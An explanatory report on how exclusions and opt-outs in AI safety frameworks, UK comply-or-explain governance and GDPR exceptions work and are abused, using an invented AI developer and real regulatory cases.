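# Justified exclusions and opt-outs in AI safety frameworks: how they work, how they are abused, and which designs resist abuse

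## What is a justified exclusion, and when does using one become abuse?

A justified exclusion is a decision to leave out a duty, risk, model or activity for a stated reason that the rule allows. AI laws, technical standards and AI companies' own safety policies all allow such exclusions. A company can use them to skip a test that makes no sense for its product, or to reserve an expensive safeguard for the models that need it. It can also use them to reduce its obligations without openly breaking any, and the two uses can look the same to outsiders.

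Northgate, an invented company, builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its published safety policy requires any model that gives a beginner "substantial help" toward making a biological weapon to run behind a filter, a second program that blocks dangerous requests. In the release report for a new model, the company writes, "Biological filter not required. Testing found no substantial help."

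Two different histories could have produced this entry in the release report, word for word. In the first, Northgate's biologists defined "substantial" a year earlier as beginners with the model completing at least a quarter more of a harmless stand-in task than beginners with a search engine. An outside laboratory ran the trial, the two groups did equally well, and Northgate left the filter off because the model didn't need it. In the second, the trial came before the definition. Beginners with the model did much better, the filter would have delayed the launch by two months, and someone proposed comparing the model with Northgate's previous one instead. The previous model was already on sale and nearly as helpful, so the new one added little by that comparison.

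### The vocabulary

Regulators use several terms for ways out of a duty, and they differ mostly in who decides. The scope of a duty is the set of companies, models, activities and risks it covers. In an exemption, the rule-maker removes a group from that scope in advance, so nobody in the group has to ask. In a waiver, an authority releases one party from the duty, usually on request. In an opt-out, a party chooses to stay outside all or part of a rule, where the rule permits it. Exclusion is the broadest term and covers any decision to leave something out. Under comply or explain, which comes from British corporate governance, an organisation either follows a provision or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

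Northgate's entry is an exclusion of an especially loose kind, because Northgate wrote the rule, judged the case and recorded the verdict.

### Six places where a duty can shrink

The filter is only one of the things a company might leave out. Staying with Northgate, a duty can narrow at any of these points:

- Whom it binds: a law covers developers above a certain revenue, and Northgate trains the model through a small partner firm.
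- Which model counts: the policy applies to each "new model", and Northgate calls a much stronger release an update.
- Which stage of the model's life: tests are due before public release, and Northgate's own engineers use the model for five months before that.
- Which risk: the policy covers biological weapons and leaves out chemical ones.
- Which safeguard: Northgate accepts that the model is dangerous, but decides that monitoring its users will do in place of the filter.
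- What the company discloses: Northgate runs the trial and blacks out the result as a trade secret.

Closing one of these loopholes leaves the others open. If a regulator forbids Northgate from dropping the filter, Northgate can still call the model an update and never run the trial that would have triggered it. Strategic scoping means choosing definitions, boundaries or exceptions to escape a duty while the risk it addresses remains.

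### Why rule-makers leave the room

Rule-makers have decent reasons to include exceptions in the duties they write. One is that a single rule fits different cases badly. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) points out that institutions write general rules while the work itself varies, so a mandated curriculum may be wrong for particular pupils and a conventional treatment wrong for a particular patient. Similarly, a rule requiring a biological filter would be wrong for an AI model that only transcribes speech. Another reason is that a rule can be too heavy for small companies. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings that open their 2025 law on the most capable models, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

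The science is also unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. A rule with exceptions is one way to act early and still be able to depart from the rule where it does not work.

Another reason to let companies decide on exclusions is that they hold much of the technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's law as a bargain based on this fact, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. But a regulator would need that same expertise to dispute an exclusion a company grants itself, so the case for company discretion is only as strong as the checking that goes with it.

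### What organisations do with it

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to argue that rigid rules often help people practise creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. They look for gaps, for sharp definitions they can avoid meeting, and for "express exemptions, exceptions, exclusions, with practices then restructured to fit within them". British financial firms, for example, avoided a payroll charge by paying bonuses in shares, then switched to fine wine when the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange.

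McBarnet's fullest example is the orphan subsidiary. British company law in the 1980s made a parent company include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled the composition of the board. A parent that wanted to hide some borrowing would set up a company with two classes of shares in equal amounts, keep one class and let its bank hold the other. The parent and the bank each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes for every one of the bank's. The parent ran the company, but the company met neither part of the definition, so the parent left its debts out. In 1989 legislators brought in a much broader definition based on actual control. Advisers responded with fifty-fifty joint ventures in which, they argued, neither side was in control.

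This is awkward for anyone drafting AI rules, because the exact number and the broad principle both failed. McBarnet concluded that attitudes to law must change along with the wording. But the work describes devices without counting them, so we cannot infer from it how often AI companies use similar ones.

A company can also leave its policy unchanged while its practice gradually departs from it. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In their account, organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, even though these structures fit the daily work poorly. Abandoning the structures would cost the organisation its legitimacy, and enforcing them strictly would expose the mismatch on record. The organisation therefore keeps both the structures and its usual way of working, and avoids comparing them. It keeps its goals vague, treats inspection as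 a ritual, and relies on everyone assuming that everyone else is acting in good faith. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies go along with this. Meyer and Rowan add that the good faith can be real, so the reviewers who sign Northgate's entry may sincerely believe that somebody else examined the trial closely. Their paper illustrates its theory with examples from schools and hospitals, and offers more hypotheses for testing than measured results.

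Symbolic compliance also involves an audience, such as a court or regulator, that accepts policies and procedures as evidence of compliance. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, traced this in American civil rights law, where broad and ambiguous statutes left managers to decide what compliance meant in practice. Many companies adopted written policies, personnel manuals and diversity training that did little to reduce discrimination. Courts then inferred fair treatment from the existence of those policies without examining whether they worked, and so adopted the companies' own reading of the law. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, reports a similar gap in fields from environmental to securities law. American law is more lenient towards firms with "effective" internal compliance structures, although there is little evidence that such structures deter misconduct.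 *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, raises the same concern about AI companies, whose new committees, documents and review procedures may satisfy a regulator without much changing their products or the risks.

### A test in four questions

Northgate's entry might be an instance of any of this, or of none. Four questions help to tell:

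1. Does the reason serve the purpose of the rule?
2. Did the company fix the criterion before the case arose?
3. Does the company deal with the risk in another way?
4. Could an outsider check the claim?

In the honest history, Northgate does well on all of them. The filter exists to keep beginners from getting help with weapons, and this model gives them no more help than a search engine does. The criterion was a year old, an outside laboratory had run the trial, and no added risk was left to treat. In the other history, the reason is only that an earlier product is nearly as dangerous, which protects nobody. Northgate chose that comparison after seeing the results and put nothing in the filter's place. The entry does not mention the comparison, so a reader would not know there was anything to object to.

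Some of these questions matter more than others. An honest company may have to settle a criterion late because models can develop abilities that nobody planned for, and it may have good reason to keep the details of a weapons trial from the public, though hardly from a regulator. A bad answer on timing or checking is therefore a reason for suspicion and a closer look. But an exclusion that does not serve the rule's purpose and leaves the risk untreated is abuse, however early the company wrote the criterion and however openly it published the result.

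The test is based on effects rather than intent, because intent is rarely provable. Several people shape a decision like Northgate's, each with a reason, and the respectable reason tends to be the one on file. One of McBarnet's interviewees spoke of "careful minuting" to give a tax scheme a business purpose on paper. Even a scheme that fails in court may not be labelled fraud, because its designers can say that they were applying the law. A test based on effects will sometimes go against a company that made an honest mistake. That would be a poor way to assign blame, but an honest mistake leaves the people whom the safeguard was meant to protect just as exposed as deliberate abuse does.

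### The frameworks and laws behind the examples

Northgate's policy has real counterparts. A frontier safety framework is a company's published document on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Most of these frameworks promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in the framework, the company will add stronger safeguards or hold the model back until it has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with such a document by December 2025, the first dating from September 2023. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Much depends on how a company interprets its own wording. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices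 creating known biological or chemical threats, and someone at OpenAI has to decide what is meaningful. The frameworks also change quickly. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) has the policy at version 3.4 by July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the companies a median score of 18% against its criteria for good risk management. A company that matched the best mark earned on each criterion would have scored 54%. These scores rate what companies promise, not what they do.

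Most such promises are still voluntary, but California has given some of them legal force. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning broad, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework and must also "implement" and "comply with" it, according to AGORA's copy of the text. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages risk from its own internal use of its models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days) and refrain from materially false statements about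 catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the approach as "very light-touch". The duty to comply with one's own framework matters most for exclusions, because an exception that the company wrote into the framework beforehand largely becomes an exception to the legal duty as well. The company may also change its framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

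In the European Union, the AI Act places binding safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, these duties apply to a frontier company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office gives it a waiver. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps by which a provider can show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code. A company that opts out of the Code must still meet its duties under the Act. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026. Under this form of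 comply or explain, the Commission expects a company outside the Code to explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less of what it is doing.

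## What has comply or explain shown in corporate governance?

Listed companies in Britain have worked under comply or explain for more than thirty years, and researchers have classified hundreds of their explanations. Most companies followed most of the rules, but those that departed from a rule often gave a poor reason or none. Investors were supposed to object to poor explanations, but seldom did until the company was in trouble.

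### From Cadbury to the current code

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under the businessman Adrian Cadbury to examine corporate governance, the way companies are directed and controlled. Investors had been losing confidence in company accounts after the wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck conglomerate collapsed with no warning in their published figures (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Access the report*). The Cadbury Committee's *The Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) included a code of best practice for boards. One provision was that the same person should not be both chairman and chief executive. The Stock Exchange required listed companies to state whether they followed the code and to give reasons where they did not. The committee expected smaller companies to struggle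 with some provisions at first, and told them to give their reasons for not complying. More than fifty countries later imitated the code.

The current UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains, has broad principles and 41 more specific provisions. Companies must apply the principles. They may depart from the provisions, such as the nine-year limit on a chair's time on the board, but the listing rules require them to disclose and explain each departure, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*.

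The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year and publishes general findings, but it leaves shareholders to judge whether a particular reason is good enough. Shareholders can question the board, vote against directors or sell their shares. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) describes the theory that unjustified departures push the share price down, which directors dislike, so they depart only when they have a convincing reason. The arrangement is cheap because it needs no inspectors and doesn't require rule-makers to foresee every company's circumstances. It also leaves the judging to people whose own money is at risk.

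The standard for explanations became stricter over the 1990s. The Cadbury Committee asked companies to give "reasons" for departures. According to the magazine Board Agenda, a 1995 successor report required companies to "explain and justify" them, and another in 1998 called for explanations to reflect the company's special circumstances.

### What the explanations contained

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) covers 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London exchange, between December 1998 and June 2004. It compares each year's annual report with eight provisions of the code. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77% to 91% over the period. The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% in 1998 to 44% by 2004.

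The explanations were much less impressive. In 17% of departures the company gave no reason at all, although a reason was mandatory. The researchers sorted the remaining explanations by whether they contained anything specific and checkable about the company. For example, two companies had not appointed a senior independent director, an outside board member to whom people can bring concerns about the chairman. BBA wrote in 1998 that three new non-executive directors (directors with no management job) had joined within the past year, and that the board needed time to settle before choosing. Anyone could check that claim against BBA's list of directors, and the reason would no longer apply once the board had settled. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered the appointment unnecessary at present, which any company could say in any year.

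For a typical provision, the researchers estimated that out of every hundred annual reports, roughly ninety complied, two departed without giving a reason, six gave an unconvincing reason and two gave a genuine one. The last figure may be too high, since the researchers didn't ask whether a specific reason made business sense. Specific explanations became more common after 2001, around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Part of that improvement came from companies with poor explanations starting to comply, which left better explainers as a larger share of the shrinking group that didn't comply.

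Seidl and colleagues read the statements that 129 of the largest listed companies in Britain and 128 in Germany published in 2006. They found 708 departures and sorted what the companies had written about each into finer categories.

| | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Companies following every provision | 52% | 14% |
| Average departures per company | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| **Share of explanations:** | | |
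| No reason given | 15% | 39% |
| Alternative practice described, no reason given | 17% | 8% |
| Empty reason | 9% | 9% |
| Objection to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| Reason tied to the company's situation | 52% | 22% |
| Other or unclear | 1% | 3% |

An empty reason is worded as an explanation but doesn't explain why the company departed from a provision. For example, the German company CeWe Color wrote that it departed from one because it wished to maintain its existing practice.

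Any of several factors could account for a good part of the gap between the countries, so the gap does not prove that German investors are worse monitors. Seidl and colleagues think that ownership matters, since many German companies have a dominant family or insider shareholder who can ask for reasons in private. German law also required companies only to disclose their departures, and the request for reasons appeared only in the code. The code dated only from 2002, and the German sample included far smaller companies.

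Some companies objected to a provision itself, which is odd because comply or explain exists for companies that a rule doesn't fit, and these companies were saying that the rule was wrong for everybody. Some of their objections were reasonable. British companies kept refusing to bar chairmen from the committee that sets executive pay, and the drafters eventually agreed and changed the code. In Germany, a number of companies objected on principle to a provision that would have made managers pay part of the cost of claims under their own negligence insurance, so the managers had a financial interest in the objection.

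The problem went beyond these two countries. In 2009 the European Commission had the consultancy RiskMetrics examine explanations from 270 listed companies in 18 EU member states and survey business associations, directors' institutes and shareholders. The resulting *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance* found that most of the explanations were not informative enough and that there was too little monitoring in many of the countries.

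### Whether shareholders were reading

If investors pressed companies for better reasons, vague explanations should improve the following year. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found no such improvement. Most companies repeated the same explanation each year until they switched to full compliance. Of all the companies in the sample that stopped following a provision, only one gave a specific reason other than a temporary, unplanned event such as a chief executive's resignation.

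In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied "serial non-compliers", companies with an established record of departures, and asked how far a good share price served to justify those departures. Seidl and colleagues thought the study was unsystematic and dismissed companies' explanations too sweepingly. The question is still a good one, as the case of the supermarket chain Morrison shows.

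Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues checked. It had no non-executive directors, and told shareholders that its directors were "mindful" of the code and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently accepted this while the business did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, soon followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 the shares had fallen almost 40% behind the market. The explanation had been just as poor in the good years, so shareholders acted because of the losses. This is one company, though Faure-Grimaud and colleagues considered the pattern common.

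Shareholders may have heard better reasons in private meetings, and a study of annual reports would not detect those. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues doubted this, because a company with a persuasive reason could print it in its annual report at almost no extra cost.

### Attempts at repair

The European Commission's non-binding recommendation *On the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014) set out what an explanation should contain. As Klaus (2015) summarises it, a company should explain, among other things, how and why it departed from the code in each case. Klaus also noted that more detailed requirements leave member states less flexibility. Six years after the recommendation, ecoDa (2020), the European confederation of directors' associations, was still calling for "continuous improvement". This call is not evidence that the recommendation worked, though it does not prove that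 it failed.

In Britain, an unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but could not show it in their own reports, according to HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). The FRC's 2021 guidance, *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting*, therefore began by telling companies to name the provisions they had departed from and to make the explanation easy to find.

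The FRC expanded this advice in the 2026 edition, the FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026). A good explanation now has five elements:

- It sets out the background and names the provision.
- It describes the alternative arrangement and gives a convincing reason for it.
- It considers the risks of departing and what the company is doing about them.
- It says whether and when the company intends to comply.
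- It is understandable and persuasive.

Two examples in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) show what these elements add. The code recommends that an outsider help to review the board's performance at least every three years. In the weak example, a company says it ran an internal review with an anonymous questionnaire, which it considered enough to encourage honest answers. In the stronger one, a company says its external review was due in 2021. It says many directors had changed over three years, and that its nomination committee discussed the matter each year and decided an external review would be of limited use. It adds that it carried out internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 using an outside survey, and that the board would choose a method for 2025 during that year.

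The two explanations differ mostly in their dates. From the weak example, a reader can't tell whether the last external review took place two years ago or ten. The stronger one gives enough information to work out that the company is at least three years past its deadline, and to ask how much longer it will use changes on the board to justify the delay. The company may still be covering for a bad decision, but a sceptical shareholder has specific facts with which to challenge it.

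It is hard to say whether the guidance has helped. The number of companies disclosing at least one departure in the FRC's annual samples fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25 in 2025. It rose to 39 out of 100 in the latest review, which the FRC published on 12 November 2026 and announced in *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). These counts are poor measures of honesty, because a fall can mean that companies comply more or that they disclose fewer of their departures. Some of the fall was probably real compliance, since a provision on aligning executives' pensions with those of other staff used to produce many departures and produced only three by 2025. The 2026 figure is the first under a new edition of the code. The FRC also examined small companies separately for the first time and found that they departed slightly more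 often.

The FRC keeps making much the same complaint about the quality of explanations. *Strides made in corporate governance reporting but more work needed*, in The Accountant, reports that one of the FRC's annual reviews found that explanations often lacked clarity and many reports contained boilerplate. The 2025 review found some explanations narrow and unclear and others highly transparent. The 2026 review found that some companies clearly explained their alternative, its risks and its duration, but called the overall quality inconsistent and still in need of improvement. The 2026 guidance again mentions several companies that reported full compliance while departing from the code. These findings are judgements rather than counts, so they cannot be compared with the 17% figure for unexplained departures two decades earlier to measure how much has changed.

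### Complying to avoid explaining

Some companies instead follow a provision that doesn't suit them because explaining would be more trouble. In a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times*, the chairman of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for failing to tick every box. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, who quote the letter, found that the companies with the worst explanations moved to compliance fastest, which suggests that any pressure on them was to comply rather than to explain better.

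In the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, a former supporter of comply or explain from the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that changes in share ownership have made this worse. Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to them. A company that departs from even one of the code's 41 provisions risks a row with shareholders and the press, so it has little reason to do so. The article concludes that comply or explain has outlived its usefulness, and that companies should instead describe how they have applied the code's principles.

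The FRC acknowledges the problem but would keep the system. In its March 2026 guidance, it complains that some people have turned a flexible framework into a compliance exercise, and it says an explanation is better evidence of good governance than box-ticking. When it published the guidance, the FRC (2026) told investors and their advisers that a well-reasoned departure is not a governance failure.

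Mechanical compliance and bad explanations probably both arise because a fund with thousands of holdings can count departures from the code more easily than it can judge the reasons for them. If the fund votes based on the count, it penalises a company with an excellent reason as much as one with none, and a company that hides its departure does better than either. That would help explain why the FRC keeps finding false claims of full compliance, although its reviews don't test for the cause.

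### The case in its favour

Compliance under comply or explain is high, and it rose quickly even on provisions that companies had resisted. In the study by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, the share of companies limiting directors' contracts to a year's notice went from 35% to 80% in under six years. The FRC's *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation* cites a survey in which 94% of FTSE 350 companies complied with all or nearly all provisions in 2014, and argues that flexibility allows more demanding standards than hard rules could set. This is plausible, because someone drafting a rule that binds every company without exception will tend to ask only for what the least suitable company can manage. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) gives the example of audit committees, which were normally fully independent in Britain well before EU law required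 listed companies to have a committee with even one independent member.

There is also some evidence that companies with good reasons for departing do well. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that shares of companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for departing returned about 5% a year more than shares of companies that departed and gave a vague reason or none. The gap was over 12% a year after adjusting for company size and the ratio of market value to book value. Companies that departed with specific reasons did about as well as full compliers. Good explanations may not have caused the higher returns, because a well-run company is likely to write better reports as well as earn more. The researchers also did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while, and thought that it might matter. A gap of 12% a year could hardly survive if many investors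 were reading the explanations and trading on them.

In the same study, the researchers estimated where flexibility is useful by dividing the number of specific explanations for departing from each provision by the number of departures with no explanation. Companies had many good reasons for lacking a senior independent director, so the freedom to depart from that provision was useful. On the minimum number of non-executive directors, 98% of companies already complied, and the rest were more likely to give no reason than a specific one. The researchers suggested that rule-makers could make a provision like that compulsory and lose very little. Although the ratio misses companies that had a good reason but never wrote it down, it is worth calculating before deciding which duties should allow exceptions.

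### What the device needs, and whether AI companies have it

Seidl and colleagues concluded that comply or explain needs "powerful external monitors", and thought it telling that other sectors had not adopted the approach. The British record suggests that such monitors need a stake in the outcome, the power to act on a bad explanation, enough similar companies to compare, and the ability to check the facts.

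The readers' stake is the weakest of these for AI companies. The governance code exists mainly to protect shareholders, who are also the ones reading the explanations. If Northgate, the invented company from earlier, leaves off its biological filter for a bad reason, its investors gain two months of sales, while most of the people an attack would hurt own no shares in it. Investors would suffer from the scandal and lawsuits, so they have some interest in preventing an attack. But that is a poor substitute for the interest of the people at risk, who have no formal part in judging the explanation.

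The public can't vote out Northgate's directors, but California's Attorney General can seek penalties and the European Commission can demand an explanation. A regulator like the Commission is in some ways better placed than a shareholder to judge a company's explanations, because its powers don't depend on the share price. But it would have to act earlier than Morrison's shareholders, who waited for four profit warnings and could still repair the board afterwards. If a regulator questioned a missing filter only after a biological attack, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

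Northgate's release report is harder to check than a corporate governance report. The date a chair joined the board is public, and the FRC found undisclosed departures by investigating what companies had reported. A reader of Northgate's report cannot find out what happened in the trial, or which comparison the company made, unless Northgate discloses it or gives someone access.

Shareholders can recognise a boilerplate explanation for a long-serving chair by comparing it with those of other companies, because they all explain a departure from the same provision. Departures from AI safety frameworks are only partly comparable. The twelve AI companies that METR counted each wrote their own rules, so a departure from one framework may have no counterpart in another. The EU's Code of Practice, however, gives its signatories a common text, so readers can compare their departures from it.

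## What does GDPR practice show about exceptions that companies grant themselves?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has governed the use of personal data across the European Union since May 2018. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds for each use, must normally tell the people concerned, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the central rules.

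A company that uses an exception in the GDPR mostly writes down its reason and files it, whereas a British board that departs from the governance code has to publish its reason. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the company first decides how the law applies to it, must be able to demonstrate that it decided correctly, and may later have to show the file to a regulator. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* describes this as a task of proving compliance "at any time". The 1995 law that the GDPR replaced required companies to notify regulators of their data processing in advance. Legislators dropped that general duty because it created paperwork without always improving protection. The new arrangement is less burdensome, but a bad reason can sit in the file for years before anyone outside the company reads it.

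### Four exceptions, one dataset

Suppose Northgate, the invented AI company, wants to train its next model on twenty years of posts from a public cycling forum. It could claim four exceptions for the same posts.

Northgate needs a legal ground, and it can't realistically ask every cyclist for consent. The ground called legitimate interests lets a company use data without consent if it passes three tests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set out the tests:

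1. Purpose: the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at present. Building a chatbot could qualify, but a vague hope of future business would not.
2. Necessity: no less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. If Northgate could train an equally good model on posts without usernames, it has to remove them.
3. Balancing: the cyclists' interests and rights must not outweigh Northgate's. This depends on the effect on them, what they would reasonably expect, and any safeguards.

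Northgate has to work through and document all three tests before it starts. Once it has built the model, it has a strong incentive to find that the balance favours it. Even beforehand, the balancing test is the easiest to skew, because Northgate does the weighing and the cyclists may not know the project exists.

Northgate must also decide whether to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of a project's risks to people and the measures against them. Article 35 requires one when a project is likely to create a high risk. The company first checks the three situations the article names, such as large-scale use of health data. It then checks its national regulator's list of projects that always need an assessment, and nine warning signs that the EU's regulators published in 2017. A project with two of these signs normally needs an assessment, and the forum project has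 at least two (large scale and new technology). A company that still considers the risk low may skip the assessment but should record why.

The assessment is the main tool for finding out how high the risk is, but a company can avoid it by deciding beforehand that the risk is low. Neither the assessment nor the decision to skip it has to be public, so outsiders learn of individual cases but cannot count how often this happens. In July 2020 the British government admitted that it had launched England's coronavirus contact-tracing programme without an assessment, after the campaign organisation Open Rights Group threatened to sue. In October 2023 the British regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot My AI, which was already open to all Snapchat users. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

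Northgate should also inform the cyclists, normally within a month, because it did not collect their data from them directly. Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform people individually where that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the company compares the effort of informing people with the effect on them of not knowing, for the dataset as a whole. It considers the number of people, the age of the data and the company's safeguards.

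In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects posts going back twenty years from pages without direct identifiers. The posts may concern millions of people it cannot contact, so the exception applies. In another, a developer collects two years of posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them. A developer that qualifies for the exception must still publish the information, list its sources as fully as it can and give reasons for any it leaves out. This exception is better designed than the other three because the company must take on another duty in place of the one it is excused from.

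In 2019 the Polish regulator fined the data broker Bisnode about €220,000 for not directly notifying most of the people whose data it held. Bisnode had copied the details of millions of businesspeople from public registers. It emailed about 90,000 of them but relied on a website notice for more than six million others, arguing that the cost of posting letters made notifying them individually too much effort. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to notify people still in business but set aside the fine. More than 12,000 of the 90,000 people emailed had objected to Bisnode's use of their data. At the same rate, some 800,000 of the others would have objected too, although people with a listed email address may not be typical.

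The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. If Northgate strips out the usernames and declares the posts anonymous, it skips the other three questions. Data is legally anonymous only if nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and removing names often isn't enough. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

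In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation holding the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. That is fair to an honest recipient, but it may also tempt a company to keep the key in one firm and the data in another. The EDPB took the ruling into account in the anonymisation guidelines it adopted in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) by Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

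A trained AI model might count as anonymous too. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relationships between fragments of words. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that $200 of queries to ChatGPT could recover more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word, some with people's contact details. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that a developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

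### How Meta changed its legal ground

Meta's case shows what can happen when a company that loses one exception may choose another. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, Facebook and Instagram used contract as their legal basis for personalised advertising. The company claimed it needed users' data to deliver the personalised service promised in the new terms they had accepted. The Austrian campaign group noyb complained the same day.

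The Irish Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead regulator because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The commission accepted the contract argument in a 2021 draft decision, but other countries' regulators objected, and the EDPB overruled the commission in December 2022. In January 2023, the commission announced fines of €390 million and gave Meta three months to comply. Meta said it had respected the GDPR, complained of a lack of regulatory clarity and said it would appeal.

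In April 2023 Meta switched to legitimate interests as its legal ground for personalised advertising and offered users a form for objecting. heise online's *EU data protection experts* notes that companies often invoke this ground when they can think of no other, and that WhatsApp, another Meta service, had made a similar switch. Meta relied on the new ground for seven months. In July the Court of Justice ruled that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to personalise advertising with their data unless they consent. Norway's regulator banned the practice from August, with a fine of a million kroner for each day Meta continued. In October the EDPB extended the ban to all the countries that apply the GDPR.

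Meta began relying on consent in November 2023, but users who refused personalised advertising had to pay €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. In April 2024 the EDPB advised that large platforms could not, in most cases, obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between personalised advertising and a fee. Meta cut its prices that November and added a free option with less personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the original two options under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission announced in December 2025 that Meta would offer users a new choice from January 2026.

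A decision on the contract argument took four years and seven months, and Meta took five and a half years to ask for consent. The argument was plausible enough that the lead regulator had accepted it. But Meta kept using people's data throughout, and each new legal ground required a new ruling. The €390 million fine was little more than one day of Meta's worldwide revenue for 2022.

### Legitimate interests for AI training

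Meta also relied on legitimate interests when it announced in 2024 that it would train AI on Europeans' public posts. After noyb complained in eleven countries, Meta paused at the request of the Irish regulator, which also asked the EDPB for what became Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests if it passes the three tests. It suggested safeguards such as a waiting period before training and an opt-out that doesn't require a reason.

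The lawyers Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical solutions. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the opinion also left out impact assessments and specially protected data, such as health data.

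Meta started training in May 2025. A consumer organisation had asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused on 23 May. The court took the preliminary view that Meta's interest was legitimate and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private. In August another German court, in Schleswig, turned down a similar request because it saw no urgency. Both were emergency proceedings, so neither court settled whether the training was lawful.

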